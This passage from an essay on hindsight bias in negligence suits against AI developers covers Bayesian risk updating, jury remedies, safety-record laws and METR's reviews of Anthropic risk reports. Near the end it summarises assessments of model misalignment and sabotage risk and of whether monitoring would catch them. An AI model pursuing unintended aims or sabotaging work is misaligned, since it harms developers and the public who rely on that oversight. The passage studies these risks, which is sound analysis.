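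None of these experiments tested AI cases, but the bias is likely to affect them too, since it has appeared in so many other settings. *Hindsight bias and law*, by Giroux, Coburn and colleagues, reviewed research on medical malpractice, forensic investigation, negligence, patents and criminal law and concluded that the bias affects all five. Its size in AI cases is harder to predict. The experiments described here also told people how events ended without teaching them about better precautions invented afterwards. Jurors in 2031 judging a model from March 2026 will know about both the injury and five years of new safety methods, and these experiments do not show how much that extra knowledge would distort their judgment.

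### When the accident is real evidence

Some scholars doubt that these reactions are mistakes. An accident is evidence about risk, and if a bridge causes a flood in its first winter, it is reasonable to raise one's estimate of how often it will do so. Bigus and Georgiou (2025), in *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*, note that several authors consider the experimental results compatible with this kind of rational updating. In one experiment they cite, people who could calculate the original probability of an event did not revise it after learning the outcome.

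The monitoring example shows how large a rational update can be. The developer's 3.8% estimate might have been an average of two possibilities. Suppose it thought there was a 90% chance that the yearly risk was 2%, and a 10% chance that some weakness it did not understand made the risk 20%:

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

An accident then happens within a year. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the possibility that made the accident more likely becomes more probable than it was before.

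| Possible yearly risk | Chance it was correct, before the accident | Chance that it was correct and an accident would happen | Chance it was correct, after the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 1.8% | 47.4% |
| 20% | 10% | 2.0% | 52.6% |

The last column shows 1.8% and 2.0%, each divided by their total of 3.8%. The new estimate of the yearly risk is 0.474 × 2% + 0.526 × 20%, or about 11.5%. This is three times the estimate before the accident, and the increase involves no error in reasoning.

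The developer should use the new figure from now on. At 11.5%, the expected loss is about $5.7 million a year, so the Hand formula requires the developer to spend $2 million on monitoring. But the developer could not have used the accident as evidence before it happened. On the reference date the best available estimate was 3.8%, so the formula did not require monitoring. A juror may well be right that the model's risk was probably about 11.5%, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the developer should have known this.

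Rational updating also cannot explain all the experimental results. In Baron and Hershey's experiment, people knew that the risk was 8%, so one patient's death gave them no new information about it, but they still judged the surgeon's decision more harshly. Kamin and Rachlinski's students may have been sensible to raise their estimate of the flood risk after learning of the flood, but this was a legal error because the judge had told them to estimate the risk from what the city knew when it decided.

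Forecasts made before an accident can also be wrong. Peters points out that researchers had not tested whether foresight or hindsight comes closer to the true probability, and Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that people may underestimate the chance of things that have not happened yet. AI developers could easily make this mistake about a new kind of failure. Hand's opinion in *The T. J. Hooper* allows a court to find a developer's optimism unreasonable even if the whole industry shared it, but the court should base that finding on warnings that were available at the time. Serious dangers often leave warning signs, so an accident makes it somewhat more likely that there were some, and the court can look for them, as the judges did in *Roe*.

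An accident can also be fair evidence about what the developer did. Suppose the parties disagree about whether the developer ran a certain safety test, and the other evidence suggests an 80% chance that it did. If a tested model has a 1% chance of causing this kind of accident and an untested one has a 10% chance, the accident lowers the probability that the developer ran the test from 80% to about 29%. This reasoning is fair because jurors are deciding what the developer did, not what it could have foreseen. Ramakrishnan's proposal to let juries infer carelessness from a model's behaviour relies on similar reasoning. In an AI case, however, probably nobody will know the 1% and 10% figures, and hindsight may lead jurors to exaggerate the difference between them.

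A reviewer can also ask whether the developer should have investigated further. Research that could have shown whether the risk was 2% or 20% had a one-in-ten chance of finding the higher figure. The developer would then have spent $2 million on monitoring to prevent $10 million of expected harm, a gain of $8 million. A one-in-ten chance of that gain made the research worth up to $800,000. A developer that refused to spend $100,000 on it might have been negligent, even though its decision not to monitor was reasonable given what it knew. This argument uses only what the developer knew on the reference date, so it would be just as strong if there had been no accident.

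Markus Kneer raises a different objection, which is that the ordinary idea of reasonable conduct already depends partly on how things turn out.

### From experiments to real verdicts

Peters warns against inferring from experiments that trials are unfair to defendants. Real trials have higher stakes and more detailed evidence, and jurors have to justify their views to each other. Peters argues that together these differences could weaken hindsight bias considerably, although nobody had properly tested this when he wrote in 1999. However, Oeberst and Goeckenjan explain that the bias comes from careful causal reasoning, so thinking harder about why something happened does not by itself remove it. A long trial that reconstructs every step towards an accident could even make the accident seem more inevitable.

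Peters also describes several tendencies that favour defendants. In a study of Delaware jurors who had heard injury claims against businesses, four out of five agreed that people are too quick to sue, and only a third thought most people who sue have legitimate grievances. Jurors may also blame badly injured people for their own injuries, because this lets them believe they could avoid the same fate. In another study, anaesthetists reviewed 12 scenarios based on real malpractice trials and disagreed significantly with the jury in five of them. In four of those five, the jury had cleared a doctor whose care the anaesthetists considered inappropriate.

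In the research Peters reviewed, American juries also ruled for plaintiffs less often than judges did in product liability and malpractice cases. This is surprising if hindsight makes juries hostile to defendants, but judges and juries may have heard different kinds of cases, because lawyers choose which cases to bring before a jury and which to settle.

Much of this evidence concerns doctors and is more than 25 years old. Jurors who sympathise with a local doctor may not feel the same about one of the world's most valuable technology companies. The Delaware study is more relevant because its defendants were businesses, and the researchers also found jurors generally favourable to them. That may not hold for AI companies, given how much public attention their accidents now attract.

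Peters adds that most people with a valid claim never make one. In a California study, only one in ten patients injured by negligence made a claim. He argues that hindsight bias may partly offset this by making the lawsuits that do go ahead more expensive for defendants, so removing only the bias could leave companies with too little reason to be careful.

This is a good argument about incentives but a poor one about fairness to a particular defendant. A careful developer that loses in court because of hindsight isn't helped by the fact that a careless competitor's victims never sued. The offset may also be smaller for frontier AI if states keep bringing cases themselves, as California has done against OpenAI.

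### How expected bias affects precautions

Companies that expect courts to be biased may change their behaviour before anything goes wrong. Bigus and Georgiou analyse this with a mathematical model of an auditor, who checks a company's accounts for investors. In the model, if the auditor misses a serious problem, the investors lose money and sue. The judge then underestimates how much work the auditor did, because the loss makes the audit look careless.

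In the model, an auditor who spends x on checking has a 1/(1 + x) chance of missing a problem. Measure x in thousands of dollars, and suppose that with no checking at all the investors' expected loss would be $100,000. The best level of checking minimises the total cost to everyone:

x + 100/(1 + x)

The auditor's spending plus the expected loss is lowest, at $19,000, when the auditor spends $9,000 and so reduces the expected loss to $10,000. If the law sets the standard of care at $9,000 and judges are accurate, the auditor will spend exactly that and avoid liability. A judge biased by knowing the outcome underestimates the auditor's effort, so the auditor has to spend more than $9,000 to seem careful enough.

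| Amount by which the judge underestimates the auditor's spending | Spending needed to avoid liability | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $9,000 | Spends $9,000 |
| $4,000 | $13,000 | Spends $13,000 |
| $12,000 | $21,000 | Spends $9,000 and accepts liability |

With a mild bias, the auditor wastes money by spending an extra $4,000 to reduce the expected loss by about $2,900. With a strong bias, avoiding liability would cost $21,000, so the auditor returns to the efficient level of care, spending $9,000 and paying for any losses, at an average total cost of $19,000. In this example, the auditor switches when the bias reaches $10,000 and is then in much the same position as under strict liability.

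If the judge also awarded punitive damages, making the auditor pay four times the actual loss, spending $21,000 to avoid liability would be the cheapest choice even with the strong bias. Bigus and Georgiou therefore expect excessive care from auditors when judges both underestimate auditors' effort and award punitive damages. American courts can award such damages, but courts in continental Europe generally cannot.

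The model assumes that the auditor knows how biased the judge will be and, in its basic form, exactly what the legal standard is. Bigus and Georgiou report similar results when the standard is vague, which is closer to an AI developer's position. But a developer cannot reliably predict the size of a jury's bias. It also has to choose among many precautions, and might prefer ones that look impressive in court to ones that work better. The model does not capture that risk, because in it more effort always reduces harm.

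Hindsight bias may waste little money when it leads developers to take precautions that are nearly worthwhile. A developer that expected jurors to overestimate its 3.8% risk as more than 4% might buy the $2 million monitoring system to prevent $1.9 million of expected harm. Society would lose only $100,000 a year, but a developer that declined the system and was unlucky could have to pay $50 million. In such cases, hindsight bias is a much bigger problem for the developer that loses in court than for the economy as a whole. The economic cost would be greater if fear of liability led developers to withhold models whose benefits clearly outweighed their risks.

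Extra care could even be beneficial if most injured people never sue. A New York study that Peters cites found one malpractice claim for every 7.6 negligent injuries. If people injured by AI sued at the same rate and every claim succeeded, developers would pay for only about 13% of the harm they negligently caused. A developer that expected to pay so little could easily spend too little on safety, even if it expected every jury to be biased against it.

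## What reduces the effect of hindsight in courts

Courts can try to reduce hindsight bias by warning jurors about it, having an expert tell them how likely the harm had seemed beforehand, or postponing evidence about the injury until the jury has decided who was at fault. The law can also have courts review how a company reached its decision instead of whether the decision was reasonable. This would leave less room for hindsight, but fewer injured people would receive compensation.

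### An expert's estimate of the earlier risk

In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń compared several remedies in ten experiments with 2,043 participants. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting any data.

In half of the experiments, participants read about a strawberry farmer who housed her workers beside a river that had flooded two years earlier. She had taken precautions in previous years, but this year she expected no flood and spent the money on the workers' kitchens instead. In one version, the river stayed low. In the other, a sudden downpour flooded the houses and killed a worker and his two children. Participants rated how likely a flood had been, whether the farmer should have been aware of a substantial risk (the measure of negligence), and how much blame and punishment she deserved.

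The table shows how much harsher the ratings were when the flood happened. The figures are Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' average ratings divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Rating | No remedy | Participants estimated the risk before learning the ending | Participants also read another possible ending | An expert gave the earlier risk |
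|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of a flood | 0.66 | 0.57 | Not significant | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Negligence | 0.61 | 0.46 | Not significant | 0.28 (not significant) |
| Blame | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Punishment | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Estimating the risk before learning the outcome helped only a little. When Kneer and Skoczeń combined these results with those from a second story, about a driver who speeds through a usually empty intersection, they found no significant reduction in the gap for negligence. Courts could hardly use this method anyway, because jurors know from the start that someone is suing over an injury.

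Reading about another possible ending worked better. It roughly halved the gap for blame and cut the gap for punishment by almost two-thirds, compared with gaps of 0.94 for blame and 1.22 for punishment in the experiment's own comparison group.

In the last version, an expert witness said there had been a 5% chance of a flood that year. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that this remedy worked best. It nearly eliminated the gap in the likelihood ratings, but its advantage over the other remedies is less certain than they suggest. They did not directly compare it with describing another ending, which reduced the gap in punishment more in both stories. The remaining gap in negligence is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to nearly 0.6.

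An expert's estimate of the probability should make hindsight less likely to distort judgments of negligence and blame, because it settles a question they depend on. Kneer and Skoczeń's statistical analysis suggests that learning of the flood made people think it had been more likely, which made the farmer seem more negligent and so more blameworthy. However, about two-thirds of the flood's effect on punishment did not depend on these judgments. An expert's estimate might therefore help a developer contest negligence but do less to protect it from punitive damages.

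Kneer and Skoczeń also showed some participants both endings side by side, and about four in five gave the lucky and the unlucky farmer the same negligence rating. When people can compare the endings, most seem to agree that the ending should not matter. This counts against an objection Kneer himself has raised, that the ordinary idea of reasonable conduct already depends partly on results.

A real trial would be much harder than the experiment. Participants heard one expert give one precise, undisputed number, and more than half still put the risk above 5%. In the earlier monitoring example, where the developer was negligent only if the yearly risk exceeded 4%, the plaintiff's expert might say 6% and the developer's expert 3%. The jury would have to choose between these estimates while knowing about the accident.

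The participants also could not check the 5% figure, so a wrong number might have influenced them just as much. Kneer and Skoczeń recognise this danger and suggest that such evidence should match the scientific consensus. Judges in continental Europe can choose the experts themselves, which removes one source of distortion, but in American and British courts the parties usually choose them. For a rare kind of AI failure, there may be no consensus for an expert to report.

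### Could a developer's own estimate do the same work?

An expert who testifies in 2031 knows about the accident, and that knowledge may bias their testimony, as it biased the German judges and the insolvency specialists. An estimate that the developer wrote down in March 2026 cannot have this bias. But the developer had an interest in a low number, because in the monitoring example, writing 3.8% instead of 4.2% would have given it a reason not to spend $2 million a year.

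Kneer and Skoczeń did not test a figure that came from the defendant, so their experiments do not show whether jurors would be more likely to accept or distrust the developer's figure. If jurors accepted it as readily as the participants accepted the expert's, the developer could almost set its own standard of care. If they distrusted it, the figure would do little to correct their bias.

A court could look at how accurate the developer's other estimates had been, but this is a weak check on estimates of rare events. Suppose a developer gave a 2% chance of an accident to each of 50 independent projects, and the true chance was 6%. On average, there would be three accidents instead of the predicted one, but there is about a 19% chance of one or none, in which case the estimates would look accurate. The check works better for common failures, such as users getting past a safeguard, because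 a court would have many more results to compare with the forecasts.

A developer's estimate is probably most useful when an independent expert examines it. The expert could check whether the estimate followed from the test results available in March 2026, and whether outside evaluators or competitors had reached similar estimates at the time. The estimate would deserve more trust if the developer had also relied on it for a decision that required an accurate figure, such as how much insurance to buy. But even an honest estimate would not be conclusive under the Hand formula.

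### Warnings to jurors

Warnings are easy to give, and American courts already use them. Peters lists standard instructions that a bad outcome does not imply negligence, and that a defendant is not negligent just because another course looks better in hindsight. Experiments have mostly found little benefit from such warnings. Fischhoff told people that others had exaggerated what they would have known and asked them to avoid doing the same, but this had no significant effect. The judge's warning in the Duluth drawbridge experiment also failed.

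In *I Knew It All Along*, Conklin (2022) argues that these warnings came too late. He recruited 132 people online and gave each of them one of two short cases. In one, a student's prank with a fake gun caused an old man's heart attack, and in the other, supporters killed two congressmen after a speech at a political rally. Half first read a warning that people tend to overestimate how likely something was when they know it happened, along with an instruction to consider the facts as someone who did not know the outcome.

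Participants then estimated how likely the defendant's behaviour had been to lead to injury. Their average estimate was 56.0% without the warning and 41.9% with it. The difference of about 14 percentage points is statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4 to 24 points. The result for the rally case alone was significant only by a lenient standard (p = 0.073).

A more serious problem is that Conklin had no foresight group, people who judged the behaviour without knowing about the injury. If such a group would have answered 42%, the warning removed the bias. If it would have answered 20%, most of the bias remained, and if it would have answered 50%, the warning made people too lenient. The warning also told participants which way they were likely to err, so some may simply have lowered their answers. Each case was only a few sentences long, and a warning's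 effect may fade over a trial that lasts weeks.

Timing is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. Conklin describes the experiment as the first to give a warning before the evidence, but according to Peters, the judge in the Duluth experiment cautioned students both before and after the evidence. Conklin's warning described the mistake more explicitly, which may matter more than its timing.

Conklin describes an earlier experiment by Clarkson and colleagues that supports that explanation. They asked people to evaluate an auditor accused of negligence. An instruction that only defined hindsight bias and mentioned that jurors are prone to it did not help. The bias was reduced by a longer version, which explained that jurors had information the auditor had lacked and called using it "certainly inappropriate and unfair".

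A judge in an AI case could be equally specific, for example by naming the test that competitors adopted in the autumn of 2026 and telling jurors that the developer could not have used it in March. But a strong instruction may make jurors more sympathetic to the defendant without making them more accurate. Clarkson and colleagues also reduced the effect of hindsight with an instruction that stressed how badly a finding of liability would hurt the auditor, which has nothing to do with what the auditor could have foreseen.

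Defence lawyers can also warn jurors about hindsight. The Jury Expert, a magazine for trial consultants, describes mock trials in which fewer jurors found negligence when lawyers repeatedly directed their attention to the time before the accident, offered a plausible alternative outcome and pointed out what people had learned only later. This is useful advice for a defence lawyer, but the drop in negligence findings does not show that the remaining findings were more often correct.

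### Experts who testify about the bias

American courts have generally refused to let defendants have a scientist explain hindsight bias to the jury. In *Hill v. Emergency Medicine of Idaho* (Zahn, 2025), a doctor had diagnosed a 44-year-old man with vertigo and sent him home. The next morning the man was unresponsive and needed treatment for a stroke. The trial judge let a medical expert for the defence testify only about hindsight bias, and the jury cleared the doctor.

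The Idaho Supreme Court held that the judge should have excluded the testimony, and it ordered a new trial. Jurors already know that "hindsight is 20/20", the court reasoned, and the expert had not connected the idea to the facts or to the standard of care. The error mattered because the expert had in effect endorsed an argument that the defence lawyers made a theme of their case. They mentioned hindsight four times in their opening statement and again in their last words to the jury.

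Stetson University's *I'm Not an Eye Doctor, but I'm Here to Help*, a commentary on the case, questions whether knowing the saying amounts to understanding the bias. The experiments support that doubt, since the Duluth judge used almost the same phrase and it made no difference. But they also don't support the expert's testimony, because general explanations of the bias have mostly failed to reduce it.

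Other courts have taken a similar view to Idaho's. According to Stetson University, a federal judge in New York wrote in 2021 that neither the court nor the prosecution could find a federal court that had admitted expert testimony on a jury's hindsight bias. In 2023 a federal court in California let the drug company Gilead argue that hindsight could mislead jurors, but without an expert. An AI developer can therefore expect to make the argument about hindsight through its lawyers. Its expert witnesses would be more useful explaining which tests existed on the reference date and how much risk the results showed. The Idaho ruling does not prevent such testimony, because it bears directly on the standard of care.

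### Judges and other professionals

Remedies that work on jurors may not work on judges. Anderson, Jennings and colleagues (1997), in *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions*, asked 157 American state judges to assess an auditor's performance and found that knowing about a bad outcome biased them. One of the two remedies they tried, asking the judges to consider alternative outcomes, made no difference, although a similar method helped Kneer and Skoczeń's participants. Kneer and Skoczeń supplied the alternative ending themselves, which participants may find easier than inventing one.

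The other remedy had the judges list everyone who would have suffered if the auditor had made the opposite decision and been wrong. Their ratings were then essentially the same as those of judges who did not know the outcome. In an AI case, a judge could list the people who would have lost something useful if the developer had withheld a model that turned out to be safe, a loss the Hand formula already allows for. But Anderson and colleagues did not ask for probability estimates, so the exercise may have reduced outcome bias without changing how foreseeable the harm seemed.

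Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, tested a simple warning on 52 novices and 49 forensic professionals who rated an offender's risk of reoffending. The warning helped the novices. The professionals showed no significant bias even without the warning, so the experiment cannot show whether it would have helped them. The experiment had three conditions, so each probably included only about 16 professionals, too few to reliably detect anything but a very large bias.

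Partly reducing judges' bias could increase waste, because in the earlier model of an auditor, mild bias led to excessive spending but strong bias did not. This is a poor reason to leave judges biased, though, because the auditor in that model knows exactly how biased the judge will be.

### Splitting the trial and asking written questions

A court can split a trial so that the jury decides fault before it hears evidence about the extent of the harm. The jury will still know that somebody was hurt. But more severe injuries seem to increase hindsight bias, and jurors can decide how much harm a developer should have expected without knowing how badly the plaintiff was hurt.

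Splitting trials helps defendants. Peters cites a 1963 study in which defendants won 34% of ordinary trials and 56% of split ones. In a later simulation, plaintiffs won 87.5% of ordinary trials and 62.5% of split ones, although those who won split trials received more money. Awards would have to be 40% higher to offset the lost cases. Neither result shows which verdicts were right, so splitting trials may have reduced bias, justified sympathy for plaintiffs, or both.

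Conklin points out practical difficulties with splitting trials. The injured person may have to testify about fault, and jurors will then see visible signs of injury, such as a wheelchair. Witnesses may have to appear twice, which adds to the cost. Some AI cases would be easier to split than others. In a claim about a hacked company, jurors could assess the developer's security tests without hearing how much money the victim lost. In a claim about a chatbot and a suicide, the conversations that prove what the model did would also reveal the suicide.

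A cheaper option is to have the jury answer separate questions on a written verdict form before it decides who wins. In an AI case, the questions could cover what a reasonable developer would have known on the release date, how likely the harm would have seemed, and what each available precaution would have cost. Conklin cites an experiment in which mock jurors became less biased after ranking the likelihood of alternative outcomes, but considers it largely irrelevant because a court would be unlikely to let a lawyer give jurors a written task. This objection doesn't apply to verdict forms, because judges already use them.

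The evidence for written reasoning is thin, however. Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) tested whether giving reasons for and against a conclusion reduced bias in 239 professional and 372 lay judges in Sweden. It helped only the professionals, and only slightly. The experiment also tested a bias other than hindsight, the effect of an eyewitness's criminal record on his perceived credibility. Jurors could defeat the purpose of a verdict form by choosing a winner first and then filling in answers to match, as some of the Duluth students may have done with their probability estimates.

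Peters recommends other modest changes, including explaining the burden of proof at the start of a trial and requiring unanimous verdicts. In one study, juries that had to be unanimous deliberated longer and corrected more of their errors. These changes would not obviously favour either side, which makes them easier to justify while the evidence on hindsight is incomplete.

### The business judgment rule

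American company law deals with hindsight more directly. Under the business judgment rule, a court does not normally second-guess directors who informed themselves reasonably, had no conflict of interest and honestly believed they were acting in the company's interest. If the decision loses a lot of money, shareholders can challenge how the directors made it, but they generally cannot win by showing it was a bad decision.

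The rule does not remove hindsight completely. It sets no fixed standard, as a safe harbour would, so a disaster may still make the directors' inquiries look inadequate. It also protects directors from claims on behalf of the company and its shareholders, but does not protect the company from claims by people it injures. Peters describes a proposal by Hal Arkes and Cindy Schipani to judge defendants in injury cases by a similar standard of good faith, though they recommended split trials instead.

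Extending the rule for directors to AI developers could be expensive for victims. Suppose the developer in the monitoring example honestly estimated a 3.8% risk when a careful competitor would have estimated 6%. Under ordinary negligence law, the developer would be liable for not monitoring. Under the extended rule, it would owe nothing if it had investigated reasonably and decided honestly. Victims would lose an average of $3 million a year, while the developer would save the $2 million cost of monitoring.

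Shareholders have less reason to complain about such a rule than a teenager harmed by a chatbot would. They choose to invest, share the profits when a risk pays off, and can spread their money across many companies, none of which the teenager can do. The rule might also have protected the tug owner in *The T. J. Hooper* if the owner had looked into radios and honestly concluded that they were unnecessary.

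Strict liability would avoid the question of reasonable care without leaving victims to pay, but careful developers would have to pay too. Peters notes that Russell Korobkin and Thomas Ulen recommended wider use of it to counter hindsight bias. Another proposal would keep negligence law but require plaintiffs to prove their case by "clear and convincing" evidence, a stricter standard than the usual one. Peters thinks this would favour defendants unfairly, and nobody knows the size of the bias well enough to choose a standard that exactly offsets it.

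The business judgment rule would be more defensible if courts applied it only to punitive damages. Kneer and Skoczeń found that knowing the outcome affected punishment more than any other rating, and that an expert's estimate of the earlier risk did not remove the effect. If a developer had investigated a risk properly and made an honest decision, the court could refuse to award punitive damages but still make it compensate the people its negligence had harmed.

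## What AI developers record about their safety decisions

To judge whether a developer investigated a risk properly, a court needs evidence from the time of the decision. The best evidence would be a rationale record, a document the developer writes at that time stating the evidence, the options and its reasons. Developers publish a great deal about safety, but little of it takes this form.

### The documents that exist

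| Document | Who writes it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer | Before the decisions it governs, with frequent revisions | The public |
| System card (test results and safeguards for one model) | The developer's researchers | Usually at release | The public |
| Risk report (the danger from a company's models at a given date) | The developer's safety staff | Every few months at Anthropic | The public, with redactions, and sometimes outside reviewers in full |
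| Safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) | The developer | Ideally before release | Managers, reviewers or regulators, and sometimes the public |
| Internal approval | The managers who decide | At the decision | Normally only the company |

The internal approval is the closest of these records to the decision itself, but outsiders hardly ever see it. A framework can show which rules applied but not whether anyone followed them. A system card reports the test results, often without explaining why the company thought they were good enough.

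Risk reports are newer. The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets rules for their timing, contents, redactions and outside review. The company had practised about four months earlier, in October 2025, with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a document close to a safety case. The report argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published two reviews with it, one by its own staff and one by METR.

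The first page of Anthropic (2025) gives an evidence cutoff of 20 August and a completion date of 26 October. This is good practice because readers can tell which evidence the writers were supposed to consider. But the report assessed Claude Opus 4 after Anthropic had released it in May, so it cannot show why the company thought the release was safe.

Outsiders also produce records. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. It would help someone judge how one of those companies used its agents that March, but it would be less useful for judging a decision about whether to release a model to the public.

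### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A California State Assembly committee analysis called its approach "very light-touch". Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and review it every year. They must publish any material change within 30 days, with a short reason. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*.

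Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets and security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted records for five years. For a document from March 2026, that period ends in March 2031. A lawsuit normally requires a company to keep relevant documents for longer, but someone who discovered an injury in the summer of 2031 might find that the developer had already lawfully deleted the full version.

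The Act also leaves out many important decisions. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The $50 million misuse in the monitoring example is far below these thresholds, and so is a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Even for catastrophic risks, a developer does not have to list the options it rejected or say who disagreed.

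New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027. The bill that the legislature first passed, in 2025, had stricter record-keeping rules. It would have required developers to keep their full safety protocol, with the date of every revision, for as long as they deployed the model plus five years, and to record their tests in enough detail for somebody else to repeat them. An amendment published by the New York State Senate replaced the article containing these rules with one closer to California's law, as the title of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* indicates. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large developers' compliance from 2028.

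The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep up-to-date technical documentation, including how they tested a model and what they found, and to give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Providers of the most capable models must also document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, a company normally sends the AI Office a report on each of its most capable models by the time it releases the model in Europe. The company must justify accepting the remaining risks, state the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification, and describe how it decided to go ahead. It must keep descriptions of its evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after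 release. These requirements come much closer to a rationale record than anything in SB 53.

The code also requires companies to allocate four responsibilities for risk and describe the allocation in their safety frameworks, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The responsibilities are overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance, which means checking independently that the arrangements work. Someone judging a decision later could use the allocation to find who should have dealt with a warning, but would need other records to learn whether the warning reached that person.

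### A record for the monitoring example

To reconstruct a decision, a judge needs its date and the evidence the developer had by then, because these determine which tests and research the judge should consider. The judge also needs the options the developer rejected, since the Hand formula compares particular precautions. A probability estimate shows how large the developer thought the risk was, and recorded dissent shows whether any of its staff thought it was larger. If the record names the approver, the judge knows whom to question. The record should also list the events that would reopen the decision, because a company that hosts a model is responsible for continuing to run it as well as for releasing it.

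In the monitoring example, the developer could monitor everyone for $2 million a year, or only the riskiest users for $600,000, which would prevent half of the expected harm. A short record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Date | 9 March 2026, before release, using evidence up to 6 March |
| Decision needed | Whether to monitor the model for serious misuse |
| Evidence | Pre-release tests, misuse reports for the previous model, and published research (copies attached) |
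| Estimate | 3.8% chance a year of misuse causing $50 million of harm, with a plausible range of 2.5% to 5.5% |
| Options and expected yearly cost, including harm | No monitoring: $1.90 million. Riskiest users: $1.55 million. Everyone: $2.00 million. |
| Choice | Monitor the riskiest users, because this has the lowest expected cost |
| Dissent | The head of security estimates 6% and would monitor everyone, because the tests did not include long conversations |
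| Approver | The chief risk officer, by name, after reading the dissent |
| Review | On 9 September 2026, or earlier if the estimate reaches 5.6%, the cost of monitoring everyone falls below $1.55 million, serious misuse occurs, or a relevant new test appears |

Writing down all three options makes the decision better and easier to defend. A developer that compared only full monitoring with none would have chosen none, and a slightly higher risk estimate would have made that choice negligent. Monitoring only the riskiest users is the cheapest option over a much wider range of risk estimates. It costs $600,000 and prevents half of a $50 million loss, so it is worthwhile if the yearly risk is above 2.4%. Monitoring everyone else costs another $1.4 million and prevents the other half, so it is worthwhile only if the risk is above 5.6%.

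A juror would therefore have to raise the 3.8% estimate by almost half before the choice looked wrong. By Rachlinski's estimate, hindsight would raise it only to 4.4%. The head of security's 6% estimate would narrowly reverse the choice, so a court would have to examine that objection closely. It could ask what the developer knew in March about misuse in long conversations, which is easier to answer than whether the whole release was careless.

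### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

Outside experts have already tried to judge records like these a few months after a developer wrote them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the danger from its models as of 15 July. One section covered misalignment, which roughly means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that section for METR and published their findings on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

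Their best guess was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk low, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples missing from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

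Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication process.

An outsider can judge from a document like this whether the stated reasons support the conclusion and whether the public version fairly represents the private one. The outsider will find it much harder to tell what the company left out of both versions, or whether the people who approved the models relied on those reasons. A poor argument also doesn't prove that the decision was negligent. If other evidence available in July would have satisfied a reasonable developer that the risk was low, the decision might have been acceptable even though Anthropic justified it badly.

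METR could examine a related question more thoroughly in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) because Anthropic shared extensive private data as well as the full report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

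In the public version of the report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A judge who had only the public version would think Anthropic had been more certain in August than it was.

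Even a review written soon after a decision can rely on evidence the developer didn't have. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because evidence from after the release, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field, indicated that the model was not capable of such automation. Using this later evidence was a sensible way to estimate the risk in May, but anyone judging the release itself would have to set it aside. They can do so only because METR explained how much its conclusion depended on that evidence.

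In another review of the same model, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident without several weeks of incident-free deployment. A period without accidents is usually weak evidence about the risk of rare ones. In the earlier example, the developer put the chance that the yearly risk was 20% instead of 2% at 10%. Three months without an accident would reduce that chance only to about 9.6%. Testing what a model can do may provide much more evidence in the same time.

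### Why a record may be unreliable

Companies write many of these documents partly to persuade the public, regulators or customers. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' safety claims are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible, so other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

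Reviewers with access to the evidence can also find ordinary mistakes. In its May review, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer to a staff survey as negative. The error may have been innocent, but a reader who saw only the total could not have found it.

A record may also omit disagreement. Kierans and colleagues describe research that found a habit of "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Safety problems persisted while companies formally complied with the rules. An AI company could similarly fill in every field of a form without recording that an engineer wanted to delay the release.

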